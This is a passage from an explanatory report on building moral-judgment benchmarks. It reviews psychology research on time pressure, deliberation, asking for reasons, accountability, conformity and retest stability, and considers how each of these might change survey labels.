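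Unequal effects also make the overall label depend on who takes part. Suppose a briefing raises approval by 15 points among graduates and 5 points among everyone else. In a sample of 70% graduates, the average shift is 0.7 × 15 + 0.3 × 5 = 12 points. In a population of 35% graduates, it would be 8.5 points. Researchers can correct for this by weighting each group's results to match the population, but only if they recorded education and kept the groups' results separate. They should also report how many people in each group passed the reading checks, since a small shift may mean few people in the group read the text.

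Measuring differences between groups for each item takes a large sample. With 600 respondents, half of them briefed, the margin of error on the overall shift is about 8 points. When comparing the shifts in two equally large groups, the margin is about 16 points, and reducing it to 8 would take 2,400 people. Testing many groups also produces false alarms, because about one comparison in twenty will look significant by chance even if the briefing affects everyone equally.

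Benchmark builders should choose a few important groups in advance, such as those defined by education, religion and politics, and look for patterns across many related items. They should still publish how many people in each group approved and disapproved of each item, with and without the briefing. Other researchers could then combine small samples, recalculate labels for another population, and see whether a briefing consistently changes one group's answers more than others'.

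## Experiments that hurry or slow moral judgments

Making people wait before they answer gives them more time to think but, unlike a briefing, no new information. It is also simpler, because it doesn't require an author, experts or a committee. Psychologists have run dozens of experiments that hurry people or slow them down, and most of the ones described below measure moral judgments, not policy opinions. These experiments mainly use sacrificial dilemmas, because psychologists designed them to test a theory about how people resolve such dilemmas.

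### The dual-process theory of moral judgment

The psychologist Joshua Greene developed the theory to explain why people judge similar sacrifices differently. In the switch dilemma, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and someone can divert it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path. Most people accept diverting the trolley but not pushing the stranger, although each act kills one person and saves five.

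According to Greene, people judge such cases with two competing kinds of thinking. Fast, effortless emotional responses make them recoil from harming someone, while slow, deliberate reasoning leads them to compare the number of lives on each side. Pushing a man to his death provokes a strong emotional response, which reasoning seldom overrides, whereas pulling a switch provokes a weak one or none. Psychologists usually call accepting the sacrifice "utilitarian", after the moral theory that judges acts by their results, and refusing it "deontological", after theories that judge acts by rights and duties.

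If the theory is right, people who have to answer quickly should refuse more often, and people who have to wait should accept more often. Adding a pause to a survey would then shift the answers in a predictable direction, but it wouldn't necessarily improve them.

### How researchers change the time and effort people spend

A deadline gives people a few seconds to answer, which should leave them with little more than a first reaction. A forced delay locks the answer buttons for a while. Mental load lets people take their time but gives them a second task to do as they think. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (2025) describes a 2008 mental-load experiment by Greene and colleagues. Dilemmas appeared on a screen letter by letter while digits scrolled past underneath. Some participants only judged the dilemmas, while others also pressed a key whenever they saw a 5. People under load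 took longer to accept the sacrifice, as Greene expected, but they did not accept it less often.

Other researchers have tired people with stress or lack of sleep, or asked them to think carefully. Some first gave people puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, hoping they would keep thinking reflectively during the dilemmas.

These methods usually compare different groups of people. The two-response design instead has the same person answer twice, once under time pressure or mental load and then again with as much time as they like. *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition* (2025), which is about how people rate different styles of thinking, used a typical version:

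1. The participant sees a pattern of crosses on a grid for two seconds and has to remember it.
2. A short case appears, and the participant has six seconds to answer. The screen turns yellow shortly before time runs out.
3. The participant picks the pattern out of four.
4. The case appears again. The participant can now think for as long as they like, with nothing to remember, and gives a final answer.

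Researchers have not agreed on a deadline or cognitive load that rules out deliberation, so the study was run again with a slightly shorter deadline and a harder pattern. A quick thinker might still manage some reasoning in five and a half seconds.

### An early result in favour of the theory

Suter and Hertwig (2011), in *Time and moral judgment*, gave 67 psychology students in Basel ten dilemmas that had divided people fairly evenly in a pilot study. The students read each dilemma, which took about 27 seconds, and then saw a question asking whether the act was morally right. One group had to answer within eight seconds, and the other had to wait three minutes before answering. In a second experiment, 80 students set their own pace, but the researchers told half of them to answer quickly and intuitively and the other half to deliberate for as long as they wished.

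| Share refusing the proposed act | 8-second limit | 3-minute wait | Told to be quick | Told to deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct physical harm, as a means to the goal | 52% | 31% | 50% | 32% |
| Direct physical harm, as a side effect | 21% | 26% | 22% | 26% |
| No direct physical harm | 42% | 35% | 41% | 39% |

Only the first row shows a clear effect, which fits Greene's theory because these dilemmas should set off the strongest alarm. But the result comes from three dilemmas and at most 40 people in each group, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The students who deliberated at their own pace took 12 seconds on average and those told to be quick took 4.5, so if the result is right, a few extra seconds had about as much effect as three minutes.

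Suter and Hertwig distracted another group of 34 people for three minutes and then asked for an intuitive answer. This group's refusal rate on the same three dilemmas was also 31%. Suter and Hertwig suggest that people kept working on the problem unconsciously. The deadline may also have made people refuse more, and anything that removed the hurry would have brought refusals back down, in which case the three minutes of deliberation added nothing.

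### Larger samples and the combined evidence

Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues (2016), in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, ran a much larger test with 1,102 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. Half had to judge each of four dilemmas within 35 seconds, and the other half had to wait 35 seconds before answering. Averaged over the four dilemmas, 48.6% of answers accepted the sacrifice under time pressure and 45.3% after the delay, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the footbridge dilemma, 25% of the hurried group accepted pushing the man, compared with 15% of those who had to wait, which is the opposite of what Greene's theory predicts. Acceptance was also lower after the delay on the switch dilemma (59% versus 66%), but slightly higher on a dilemma about throwing an injured man out of a sinking lifeboat (51% versus 46%).

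The contrast between the groups may have been weak. If these people read at the same pace as the students in Basel, the hurried group had about eight seconds left to think, and the other group had to wait only about eight seconds after reading. In a separate session, Tinghög and colleagues checked that time pressure affects reasoning, using a question about jellybeans with a tempting wrong answer. With a seven-second limit, 33.8% gave that answer, compared with 18.3% after a 20-second wait. Because the session and its time limits were different, this check doesn't show how much a 35-second limit hurried anyone.

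Other experiments also have conflicting results. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* lists some studies in which time pressure made people accept fewer sacrifices, some in which it made them accept more, and some in which it made no difference. In some studies, the effect depended on details of the dilemma, such as whether killing one person would save five people or 500.

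Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, combined 68 studies with 14,003 participants, counting only judgments about what someone should do. On average, slower or more careful thinking raised acceptance by 0.06 standard deviations (95% interval 0.00 to 0.12). For a dilemma that splits people evenly, that increase is two or three percentage points.

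Even that average may be too high, because small published studies with results against the theory were nearly absent, which suggests that some went unpublished. One standard correction for the missing studies moved the average to −0.02 and another to −0.11, although the second tends to overcorrect. The average was only 0.03 for dilemmas like the footbridge, where the effect should have been largest.

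Direct attempts to replicate well-known results support the same conclusion. Gouiran and Cova (2024), in *Intellectually Rigorous but Morally Tolerant*, report that the effects of both hurrying people and prompting them to reflect have been hard to replicate. They cite, among other evidence, a project that repeated two influential experiments, one on mental load with 85 people and one on reflection puzzles with 298.

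An average near zero could hide real effects in opposite directions. Rehren found that results varied a great deal, with most of the variation within individual studies. So a pause might well change answers to some dilemmas, but nobody can yet predict which dilemmas or in which direction.

### First and final answers

Comparing groups shows only the net effect of extra time, while the two-response design also shows how many people change their minds. Each person's two answers form one of four patterns, shown below with invented results for 100 people.

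| First answer | Final answer | People |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Accept | 42 |
| Refuse | Accept | 8 |
| Accept | Refuse | 7 |
| Refuse | Refuse | 43 |

Acceptance rises from 49% to 50%, although 15 people have changed their answers. On Greene's theory, most people who accept in the end should have refused at first and then reasoned their way out of it. Psychologists test this with the non-correction rate, the share of final acceptances that were already acceptances the first time:

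non-correction rate = accept–accept / (accept–accept + refuse–accept).

In the example it is 42/50, or 84%. The same calculation for final refusals gives 43/50, or 86%.

Bago and De Neys (2018) used this design in a series of studies in *The intuitive greater good*. Participants gave their first answer under a deadline while remembering a dot pattern. One of the studies had 101 participants. In one dilemma, water is flooding a submarine, and the commander can save 12 people, or 60 in an extreme version, only by diverting it towards four others, including the commander's own brother. The lecture slides *Conflicting Evidence against a Dual-Process Theory of Moral Judgement* set out the results. In the vast majority of cases, people who accepted the sacrifice in the end had accepted it from the start. Across the studies, 84.2% of final refusals had also been refusals at first, and the figure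 for acceptances was within half a percentage point of that.

A high non-correction rate can be misleading when nearly everyone accepts. If 90 of 100 people accept at once and the other ten accept after thinking, the rate is 90%, even though everyone who first refused changed their answer. This matters for the first study, in which most people accepted. The second study is more convincing because few people accepted the sacrifice and reversals were still uncommon.

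People might also repeat their first answer just to look consistent. Bago and De Neys checked this by asking a separate group only once, without time pressure. In that group, 85.4% accepted, almost the same as the 84.5% who accepted in the second of two answers. So answering twice did not distort the total, though it could still have stopped equal numbers of people from switching in each direction.

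Greene has since accepted that neither answer is reliably faster, in a reply to De Neys's critique of the idea that reasoning corrects intuition (*Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, 2022). He still thinks that the two answers come from different processes, one more emotional and one more rational. As evidence, he cites patients with brain damage, who accept more or fewer sacrifices than healthy people depending on which region is damaged. He may be right, but without a difference in speed there is little reason to expect a pause to favour one answer over the other.

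Slow answers are not a good sign of careful reasoning either. According to *Use of a Rasch model to predict response times*, people take longest over a dilemma when it favors one answer about as strongly as they lean toward the other. For example, someone strongly inclined to accept sacrifices may take a long time over the footbridge dilemma, while the switch dilemma may slow down someone strongly inclined to refuse them. A survey can use response times to find the items people are torn about, but it shouldn't give extra weight to the people who took longest.

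### Refusing a sacrifice or just not acting

In the usual dilemmas, people who refuse the sacrifice also choose to do nothing. A tired or hurried person might therefore refuse out of caution about acting, without giving any more thought to the victim's rights. The CNI model, which Gawronski and colleagues published in 2017, separates these possibilities. It assumes that a person follows the consequences with probability C. Otherwise, they follow a moral norm with probability N. If they do neither, they choose inaction with probability I. In a standard sacrificial dilemma,

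share refusing = (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)I.

Suppose C is 0.3 and both N and I are 0.5. The share of people who refuse is then 0.35 + 0.175, or 52.5%. If mental load raises I to 0.7 and changes nothing else, refusals rise to 59.5%. A researcher who sees only the refusals might conclude that load made people care more about moral rules.

Researchers estimate the three numbers separately by adding dilemmas in which the norm calls for action, such as stopping someone else's harmful plan, and dilemmas in which the harm outweighs the benefit. When Gawronski and colleagues did this, load increased the preference for inaction but did not affect how much people responded to consequences. In more recent experiments in *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* (2025), by contrast, heavy load made people more likely to choose the greater good when that meant acting, but made no difference when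 it meant doing nothing.

As the lecture slides point out, a preference for inaction can't explain why Suter and Hertwig's results differ from those of Bago and De Neys, because both pairs of researchers counted inaction as refusal. This preference is still a problem for moral labels. If an item asks only whether a person should act, its label mixes moral objections with reluctance to act. A benchmark builder could write a second version in which the harmful act will happen unless the person stops it, and check whether the verdict on the act stays the same.

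The model also assumes that some people are undecided and answer more or less at random. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer (2026), in *Norm conflicts and morality*, found evidence in favour of letting people skip a dilemma when they feel conflicted. A benchmark that allowed this could report the undecided as a third group.

### People who tend to reason more

There is better evidence that people who reason more accept more sacrifices. *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures* (Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues, 2020) reports eight studies with 4,204 people, using questionnaires, reasoning tasks and brain scans. People who reasoned better, or who liked careful thought more, were more willing to accept harm for the greater good. They were no less averse to causing harm, which counts against the explanation that they were simply colder.

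However, this correlation compares different people, while a pause is supposed to change the same person's answer. Like high scorers on a knowledge quiz, people who reason more may differ from others in upbringing or religion, and a 30-second wait would not change that. Gouiran and Cova describe research by Ward and King on acts that are disgusting but harm nobody. More reflective people condemned such acts less, even when they had to answer quickly, so the difference evidently did not depend on thinking for longer at that moment.

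The correlation also depends on the question. Gouiran and Cova point out that reflective people are more likely to find a sacrifice permissible, but no more likely to find it required. In two studies by Royzman and colleagues, high scorers on a reflection test more often said the sacrifice was allowed but optional, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.29. Their scores did not predict the view that the sacrifice was both allowed and required (−0.03 and −0.13). Gouiran and Cova's explanation is that reflective people are more lenient towards wrongdoing in general. In samples of 455 and 428 people, more reflective people judged minor offences less harshly, and this leniency helped explain their answers to the dilemmas.

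"Is it acceptable?" and "Is it the best thing to do?" are therefore different benchmark items. If people are asked only the first question and their answers seem to favour the greater good more after a pause, they may have become more tolerant of the act without coming to recommend it.

### Which techniques change how people think

If a pause doesn't change people's answers, they may have thought about the question and reached the same view, or they may not have thought about it at all. About half of the results in Rehren's analysis came from studies that checked whether the technique had worked, and nearly all of those reported success. But the most common check was to compare response times, and anyone prevented from answering for three minutes will take at least three minutes, whether or not they spend the time thinking.

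A better check is whether people get more right answers to a problem that rewards thought. Short deadlines and delays passed this check when Tinghög and colleagues used a jellybean question. Some of the studies in Rehren's list also gave people feedback on reasoning puzzles and confirmed that their scores improved, but that improvement may not carry over to moral questions. Gouiran and Cova suggest that many of the usual techniques may fail to increase or reduce reflection at all.

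Rehren considers several ways a technique could change answers without changing how deeply people think. A short deadline may stop people from understanding the dilemma, and telling people to think carefully may lead them to give the answer they assume the researcher wants. The effect across studies where checks indicated that the technique had worked was 0.11 standard deviations, or four to five percentage points on an evenly split item, so failed techniques may account for some of the weak results. Studies that combined techniques, such as a delay with an instruction to think carefully, averaged −0.09, the opposite direction from what Greene's theory predicts, although they might have been expected to show the largest effect. Tiring or stressing people had the largest effect, but doesn't help someone who wants respondents to think more.

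A survey could also ask respondents for written reasons or tell them that they will have to defend their answers. Either gives them something to do with the extra time, whereas a delay alone leaves them to decide how to use it.

### What a pause could add to a moral survey

Most of these experiments compare slow answers with hurried or distracted ones, but people answering a raw survey already choose their own pace. Only two studies in Rehren's list, by Ham and van den Bos and by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, compared a forced delay with ordinary conditions, and both also told people to think carefully. Any effect in the other experiments on delay could arise because the deadline made answers worse. If so, adding a delay to a survey that has no deadline would not improve its answers.

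Bago and De Neys's results suggest that about 16% of final answers differ from a first answer given under pressure. That is below the 23% of respondents who switched when Jenke and King repeated political questions with no treatment, though the questions and procedures are too different for a close comparison. Some of the 16% may be ordinary switching, and some may be people correcting mistakes they made in a rush. People who aren't rushed the first time should have fewer mistakes to correct.

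Vega and others also found that few people revise their first moral judgment when they get the chance. People who felt less sure of their first answer were more likely to change it and spent longer rethinking it. People felt more sure of extreme judgments than of moderate ones, whichever side the judgments favoured. A pause will therefore probably change the most answers on items where many people are unsure, and almost none where nearly everyone has a firm view.

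In the earlier example, full deliberation would raise approval from 40% to 55%. If a pause raised approval by 2.5 percentage points, roughly Rehren's average before any correction, the recovery ratio would be 0.17; if it lowered approval by the same amount, the ratio would be −0.17. Distinguishing these two effects would take about 3,000 people in each group, and would establish only the direction of the effect for one item.

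These experiments also can't show whether people were moving towards the answers they would give after deliberation, because none included a group that deliberated. De Neys (2020), in *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy*, calls it a fallacy to treat an answer as correct just because it came from slow thinking, though researchers sometimes assume that the later answer is better. People can use the extra time to find excuses for a first reaction or to talk themselves out of a sound one. If more people accept pushing the stranger after a delay, that is evidence of second thoughts, but it counts as progress towards a considered judgment only if people who have heard both sides also move that way.

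Sacrificial dilemmas are a poor guide to other moral judgments. They involve strangers and certain death, and their descriptions include every relevant fact, so there is little left to find out or remember. Everyday cases often leave more to work out. Given half a minute, someone judging whether Maria should break her promise to her elderly neighbour might remember a relative who fell, or imagine how the neighbour would feel. A pause could matter more in such a case, but the person could not learn how dangerous falls are just by pausing.

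Even the link between slow thinking and greater-good answers may be specific to these dilemmas. Kahane (2012) compared dilemmas in which the greater-good answer goes against most people's intuitions with dilemmas in which it matches them. People found it harder to go against the common intuition, whether that meant choosing the greater-good answer or rejecting it. For example, if most people readily accept a kind lie, someone who insists on honesty may have to deliberate more.

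A benchmark builder who wants respondents to pause before answering should first test the pause on a varied sample of items, including some about promises, honesty and family duties. Respondents could be allowed to answer at once, made to wait 30 seconds, or made to wait while doing an unrelated task. If the two delayed groups give the same answers, any effect of waiting does not come from deliberate thought during the wait. The test should come before any large-scale use, because a three-minute wait for 100 respondents on each of 5,000 items would take 25,000 hours.

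## Asking for reasons and announcing an audience

Instead of making respondents wait, researchers can ask them to think of reasons for their answer, or tell them that they will have to explain it to someone. Psychologists call the second instruction an accountability manipulation. Researchers often give both instructions at once, but the two could work quite differently. Respondents who look for reasons in private may notice something they had missed, but if they expect an audience, they may also wonder which answer will make a good impression.

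### Thinking about reasons before answering

The best evidence on moral judgments comes from *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, by Ng, Luke and Gawronski. It reports three experiments with 917 people: American workers on MTurk, students in a laboratory and British workers on Prolific. Everyone judged whether the act in each of 48 dilemmas was acceptable. The researchers told one group to think about reasons that would justify their answers, and warned them that they would have to explain their reasoning at the end. They told another group to trust their gut reactions, and said they would not need to explain their answers. In the third experiment, a further group took a moment to think about their gut reactions.

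The researchers analysed the answers with the CNI model, which separates the influence of consequences (C), moral norms (N) and a preference for inaction (I). Each scenario came in four versions. The examples below adapt a scenario about police officers who torture a suspect. The percentages are averages over all twelve scenarios in the three experiments.

| Act | Norm | Better outcome | Acceptable, no reasons | Acceptable, reasons |
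|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture a suspect to find kidnapped children | Against acting | From acting | 41% | 39% |
| Torture a suspect to find stolen paintings | Against acting | From not acting | 15% | 13% |
| Stop a colleague's torture over paintings | For acting | From acting | 83% | 85% |
| Stop a colleague's torture over children | For acting | From not acting | 56% | 58% |

The first two rows give C, because they have the same norm and differ only in outcome. Without reasons, acceptance is 41% in one and 15% in the other, so C is about 0.26. The second and fourth rows have the same kind of outcome but opposite norms, and acceptance differs by 41 points. In the model, norms affect only the 74% of judgments that consequences don't determine, so N is about 0.41/0.74, or 0.55. Fitting all four rows together gives an N of 0.56.

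N was 0.61 among people who thought about reasons. C was 0.26 and I was 0.54 in both groups. Thinking about reasons therefore made people slightly more opposed to causing harm and slightly more in favour of preventing it, whatever the outcome.

This conflicts with Greene's theory that reflection favours the greater good, under which asking for reasons should raise C and leave N unchanged. The reasons group in the third experiment spent about one second longer per dilemma than the gut-reaction group, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so the extra thought did not come from extra time. People who thought about their gut reactions had about the same N (0.59) as those who followed them (0.61), while the reasons group scored 0.67.

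A higher N doesn't show that people thought about rules, because nobody recorded their thoughts during the task. They may have become less willing to accept torture because they thought about the wider effects of allowing it.

The change is small for a benchmark, at about two percentage points in each row. In the first row, which has the form of the usual sacrificial dilemma, it could be due to chance. An item with 40% approval would move to about 38% or 42%, depending on whether the act causes or prevents harm. The comparison group is also a poor stand-in for a raw survey, because the researchers had told most of its members to follow their gut reactions. People given no instruction may already think of some reasons, in which case asking for them would change even less.

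### Doubts about the model

Baron and Goodwin (2021), in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, object that the CNI model needs answers that make little sense in order to estimate a preference for inaction. In the second and third rows of the table, the norm and the outcome support the same choice, yet 15% of answers accept the harmful act and 17% reject the helpful one. Baron and Goodwin suspect that many of these answers come from people who understood the dilemma differently from its author, for example by doubting that the paintings matter so little.

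They illustrate the point with a health provider that can either give everyone a cheap cancer test, saving 1,000 lives, or give half its members a better test, saving 1,100. The first option treats people equally, but the second saves more lives. If the cheap test also saved more lives, hardly anyone would have a reason to choose the other one. When items are this clear, few odd answers remain, and the model can no longer estimate all three numbers.

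The students' results partly support this objection. When they thought about reasons, their acceptance of harmful acts with worse outcomes fell from 15% to 10.5%. In the two versions where norms and outcomes conflict, acceptance changed by only about one percentage point. The students may simply have read more carefully and made fewer mistakes. That would raise both C and N, and both rose in that experiment. Careful reading explains the Prolific results less well, because there the answers also shifted towards the norm in the versions with a conflict.

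Ng, Luke and Gawronski checked their result by dropping five questionable scenarios and by calculating the three measures in other ways. The effect on N remained, but it was much smaller in some of these analyses. The preference for inaction is the least dependable of the three measures. When the same people took the test again, their two scores for it correlated at only 0.41, compared with more than 0.80 for C and N, so a benchmark builder shouldn't use it to correct labels.

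### Reasons given after the answer

Reasons seem to have less effect once people have answered. In *Reasons probably won't change your mind* (Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues, 2018), people chose between two options in a moral dilemma, then read reasons for the option they had chosen, for the other option, or for both. People who saw only opposing reasons changed their minds more often than those who saw only supporting reasons, but the difference was consistently small. Whatever they read, people were more likely to keep their first decision than to change it. They also rated the reasons for their own choice more favourably.

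The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that people usually reach a moral verdict by intuition and then look for arguments to support it, as a lawyer does for a client, although he accepts that private reasoning can sometimes overrule a weak intuition. According to *Is the Emotional Dog Blind to Its Choices?*, when researchers secretly switch people's answers, some fail to notice and give reasons for the opposite of what they chose seconds earlier. People can also hold on to a verdict without any reason, which psychologists call moral dumbfounding. *Reasons or Rationalisations* studied this with taboo acts that harm nobody and found that few participants consistently stated, endorsed and applied a principle about harm.

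Someone who cannot state a reason may still be responding to one. Stanley (2019) found that people judged taboo acts more severely after researchers drew their attention to harm that could have happened but didn't. A person may condemn an act because it was risky, then struggle to defend the verdict when an interviewer points out that nobody got hurt. Discarding a respondent's answer because the written reason is weak would therefore be a mistake. An eloquent reason also doesn't guarantee that the judgment was considered, since the person may have composed the reason afterwards.

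If Haidt were right about every case, asking for reasons in advance would change nothing. Ng, Luke and Gawronski's result is small, so it counts only modestly against that view. Asking for reasons before the answer makes sense, but a direct test would ask the same people for the same reasons either before or after they answer.

### Who will hear the explanation

Philip Tetlock, an American psychologist, has studied how people's thinking changes when they expect to justify themselves. *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) reports an experiment in which 325 people gave their opinions on affirmative action, university tuition fees, a freeze on nuclear weapons and capital punishment. Some believed that their answers were anonymous. Others expected to defend them in a recorded conversation with another participant, whose views were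 liberal, conservative or unknown to them. Half wrote down their thoughts before answering, and half afterwards.

The researchers scored the written thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7. Someone who wrote only that capital punishment is barbaric would score 1, while someone who wanted to punish terrible crimes but worried about executing the innocent would score 3. Opinions also ran from 1 to 7, with higher numbers meaning more liberal views.

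| Expected audience | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, answer first | Opinion, thoughts first | Opinion, answer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

People's thoughts were most complex when they wrote them down before answering and didn't know the audience's views. Tetlock and his co-authors suggest that they were anticipating objections from either side. When people wrote after answering, expecting an audience made their thoughts simpler and more one-sided, because they were now defending a position. Everyone who expected an audience knew about it before answering, so the difference came from when they wrote, not from when they learned about the audience.

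People who knew the audience's views shifted their answers towards those views, but only if they wrote down their thoughts before answering. Among them, the gap between those expecting a liberal and those expecting a conservative was 1.12 points, compared with 0.04 among people who answered first. People seem to have used the time to imagine how the other person saw the issue. Asking for reasons could therefore increase conformity if respondents can guess what the reader wants to hear.

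Even the best combination averaged only 2.05, about halfway between a one-sided answer and one that recognises two sides. People facing an unknown audience thought in more complex ways, but their average opinion differed from the anonymous group's by only 0.12 points. Some may have changed their minds in opposite directions, but there is no way to tell because each person answered only once. If the same is true of moral judgments, an unknown audience might improve the thinking behind a label while leaving the label almost unchanged.

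Tetlock, who reviewed this field with Jennifer Lerner in 1999, told Government Executive in 2017 that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. He said it helps only when people expect to answer to an audience they respect and whose views they don't know, and feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done. Those conditions are hard to meet at work, where people usually know what their clients and managers want. *Do the Right Thing* studied staff from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. It found that accountability could lead them to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

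### Conformity and looking good

All of Tetlock's questions concerned policy, but people also conform on moral dilemmas. The usual method for studying conformity comes from Solomon Asch, who had actors give wrong answers about the length of lines before the real participant answered. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* lists an experiment by Kundu and Cummins (2013) that applied this method to moral dilemmas and found strong conformity, though with only 33 students.

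Paruzel-Czachura, Wojciechowska and Bostyn (2023), in *Online Moral Conformity*, tested the same idea over Zoom with 120 adults. Some answered alone, and others aloud after four actors posing as participants. On eight of the dilemmas, all the actors gave the answer that had been less popular in earlier research. When they rejected the greater-good choice, average support for it fell from 73% to about 60%. When they accepted it, support rose from 16% to 31%. Nobody who answered alone approved of a doctor killing a healthy patient and using his organs to save five others, but 15% of those who had just heard the four actors approve did.

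Conformity was statistically clear on only four of the eight dilemmas, although answers to all eight moved in the expected direction. Participants answered each dilemma only once, so some of them may have said yes without believing it. *Moral conformity in a digital world* distinguishes conforming to win approval from conforming because other people's answers seem like evidence about a difficult question. The second motive might be part of sensible deliberation, but a label that reflects the first records what people say to win approval instead of their moral judgment.

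Online surveys involve less social pressure, and the evidence on whether people conform in them is mixed. *Conformorality* (Lisciandra, Colombo and Nilsenova, 2012) found that moral judgments are open to conformity, especially when other people are strongly present. According to Paruzel-Czachura and her co-authors, people in that research conformed when they answered aloud with others but not when they read the others' answers on a screen. By contrast, in *The effects of individual moral inclinations on group moral conformity* (Marton-Alper, Sobeh and Shamay-Tsoory), 363 people rated moral decisions online before and after seeing other people's ratings, and they tended to move towards the group.

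Some majorities may also be more persuasive than others. In *An Asymmetric Moral Conformity Effect*, Bostyn and Roets gave people invented figures on how earlier participants had answered trolley dilemmas. In both studies, people conformed strongly to a majority that refused the sacrifice and very little to one that accepted it. Bostyn and Roets concluded that people are less willing to appear to care only about outcomes. But Hennig and Rebholz, in *Applying the Advice Taking Paradigm to Moral Cognition Research*, point out that the studies measured judgments only after people had seen the figures, so they did not show anyone strategically changing an answer. The Zoom experiment found no such asymmetry. Its clearest effects were mostly towards the greater good, although three of those four dilemmas started near zero, where a small rise is easy to detect.

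There is other evidence that people can gain by refusing. Ng, Luke and Gawronski cite research in which observers thought better of people who followed moral norms than of people who maximised good outcomes. They also cite research in which people who worried more about others' disapproval gave fewer greater-good answers.

This leaves two explanations for the higher N in their own experiments. Looking for reasons may have led people to take norms more seriously, or expecting to explain themselves may have made them choose answers easier to defend. The researchers acknowledge both possibilities but cannot separate them because the same group received both instructions.

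It also makes Tetlock's unknown audience harder to create for moral questions. Even a respondent who knows nothing about the reader can guess that most people would prefer a neighbour who says it is wrong to push a stranger off a bridge. The respondent may then treat the audience's views as known and lean towards refusing to push.

### A prompt for a moral survey

These findings suggest wording along the following lines:

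> Before you answer, write one sentence for each possible answer, giving the best reason you can think of for it. Then choose the answer you think is right. At the end, we will pick a few of your answers and ask you to explain how you reached them. The person who reads your explanations may or may not share your view. Your payment does not depend on which answer you choose.

The prompt asks for reasons before the answer because people who have already answered tend to defend what they said. It asks for a reason on each side because Ng, Luke and Gawronski asked for reasons that would justify the person's own response, which could encourage one-sided thinking. People explain only a few of their answers, as in Ng, Luke and Gawronski's first experiment, where they had to justify five of their 48 answers, chosen at random. This also keeps the writing at the end short. The last two sentences of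 the prompt are meant to discourage people from guessing which answer the researcher wants.

The request for both sides is the least tested part of the prompt. Participants in the 2018 study by Stanley and colleagues read reasons that the researchers supplied, whereas this prompt makes people think of their own, and does so before they choose. The request may also backfire on items where one answer is plainly wrong, because someone who has to invent a good reason for cruelty may conclude that the researcher considers the question open. A benchmark builder could restrict the prompt to items on which a raw survey shows real disagreement.

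The two parts of the prompt also need separate tests. Researchers could randomly assign people to receive the request for reasons, the announcement of an audience, both or neither. Suppose these are the shares who approve of an act that breaks a moral norm for a good purpose:

| | No audience | Audience |
|---|---|---|
| No request for reasons | 40% | 35% |
| Request for reasons | 44% | 39% |

Asking for reasons raised approval by four points, and announcing an audience lowered it by five. Approval therefore fell only from 40% in the raw survey to 39% with the full prompt, and someone who compared just those two figures would conclude that the prompt did almost nothing. If full deliberation would raise approval to 55%, only the request for reasons is worth keeping.

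Announcing an audience may have little effect on anonymous paid workers. Tetlock's participants signed their names and expected to meet their audience, while a worker on Prolific expects at most to type a few sentences for a stranger. The only audience the worker cares about may be the researcher who approves the payment, and the worker may try to guess what that researcher thinks.

Even so, Ng, Luke and Gawronski's instructions affected paid workers. N was higher than in the gut-reaction group by 0.54 standard deviations on MTurk and 0.36 on Prolific, compared with 0.36 among students in the laboratory. However, the online figures exclude the 16% to 18% of people who finished the survey but failed an attention check. The experiments were also published in 2023, and workers can now get a reason for each side from a chatbot without thinking about the question.

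Researchers could make the audience more real by holding short video interviews with a few randomly chosen respondents and telling everyone in advance that they might be chosen. This would also make it harder for respondents to rely on a chatbot, but it could discourage people from taking part. Tetlock's accountable participants rated their nervousness at 4.30 out of 7, compared with 3.11 for the anonymous group, although they also enjoyed the experiment more. If anxious people drop out, or give safer answers because someone will see their face, the interviews will distort the labels. A pilot should compare completion rates as well as answers, and include a group that writes reasons anonymously.

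## Asking the same moral question again days later

In a retest, respondents get the same question again, with no new information and no instruction to think. Some change their answer because they have reconsidered, and others because they are unsure and lean different ways on different days. A reconsidered answer may be a better label than the first, but if someone is wavering, neither answer is very reliable.

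### The kidney-allocation studies

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people on Prolific which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. The study ran ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 of these choices in each. Six of the choices appeared in every session. The researchers varied the order of the patients and of the facts about them to make the repetition harder to notice.

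Three of the six choices were meant to be easy and three to be hard. In one hard choice, patient A would gain 25 years of life and patient B 20, and A had two elderly dependents to B's one. But B had waited seven years, two more than A, and would be able to work longer hours. About 63% of answers favoured A.

The researchers measured response stability, the percentage of times a person gives their most frequent answer to a repeated question. Someone who picks A eight times out of ten is 80% stable, and with two options the minimum is 50%. In the second of two studies, average stability was 99.0% to 99.6% on the easy choices and 85.8% to 87.9% on the hard ones. Only 5 of the 52 people analysed gave the same answer every time on all six choices.

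The result for the easy choices was almost guaranteed, because more than 99% of all answers to them favoured the same patient, which left little room for switching. The same reasoning applies to any item with two possible answers. If 95% of people in a raw survey condemn an act, then on average no more than about 5% of their answers can differ from their usual view. A benchmark builder can therefore save retests for the items that divide people.

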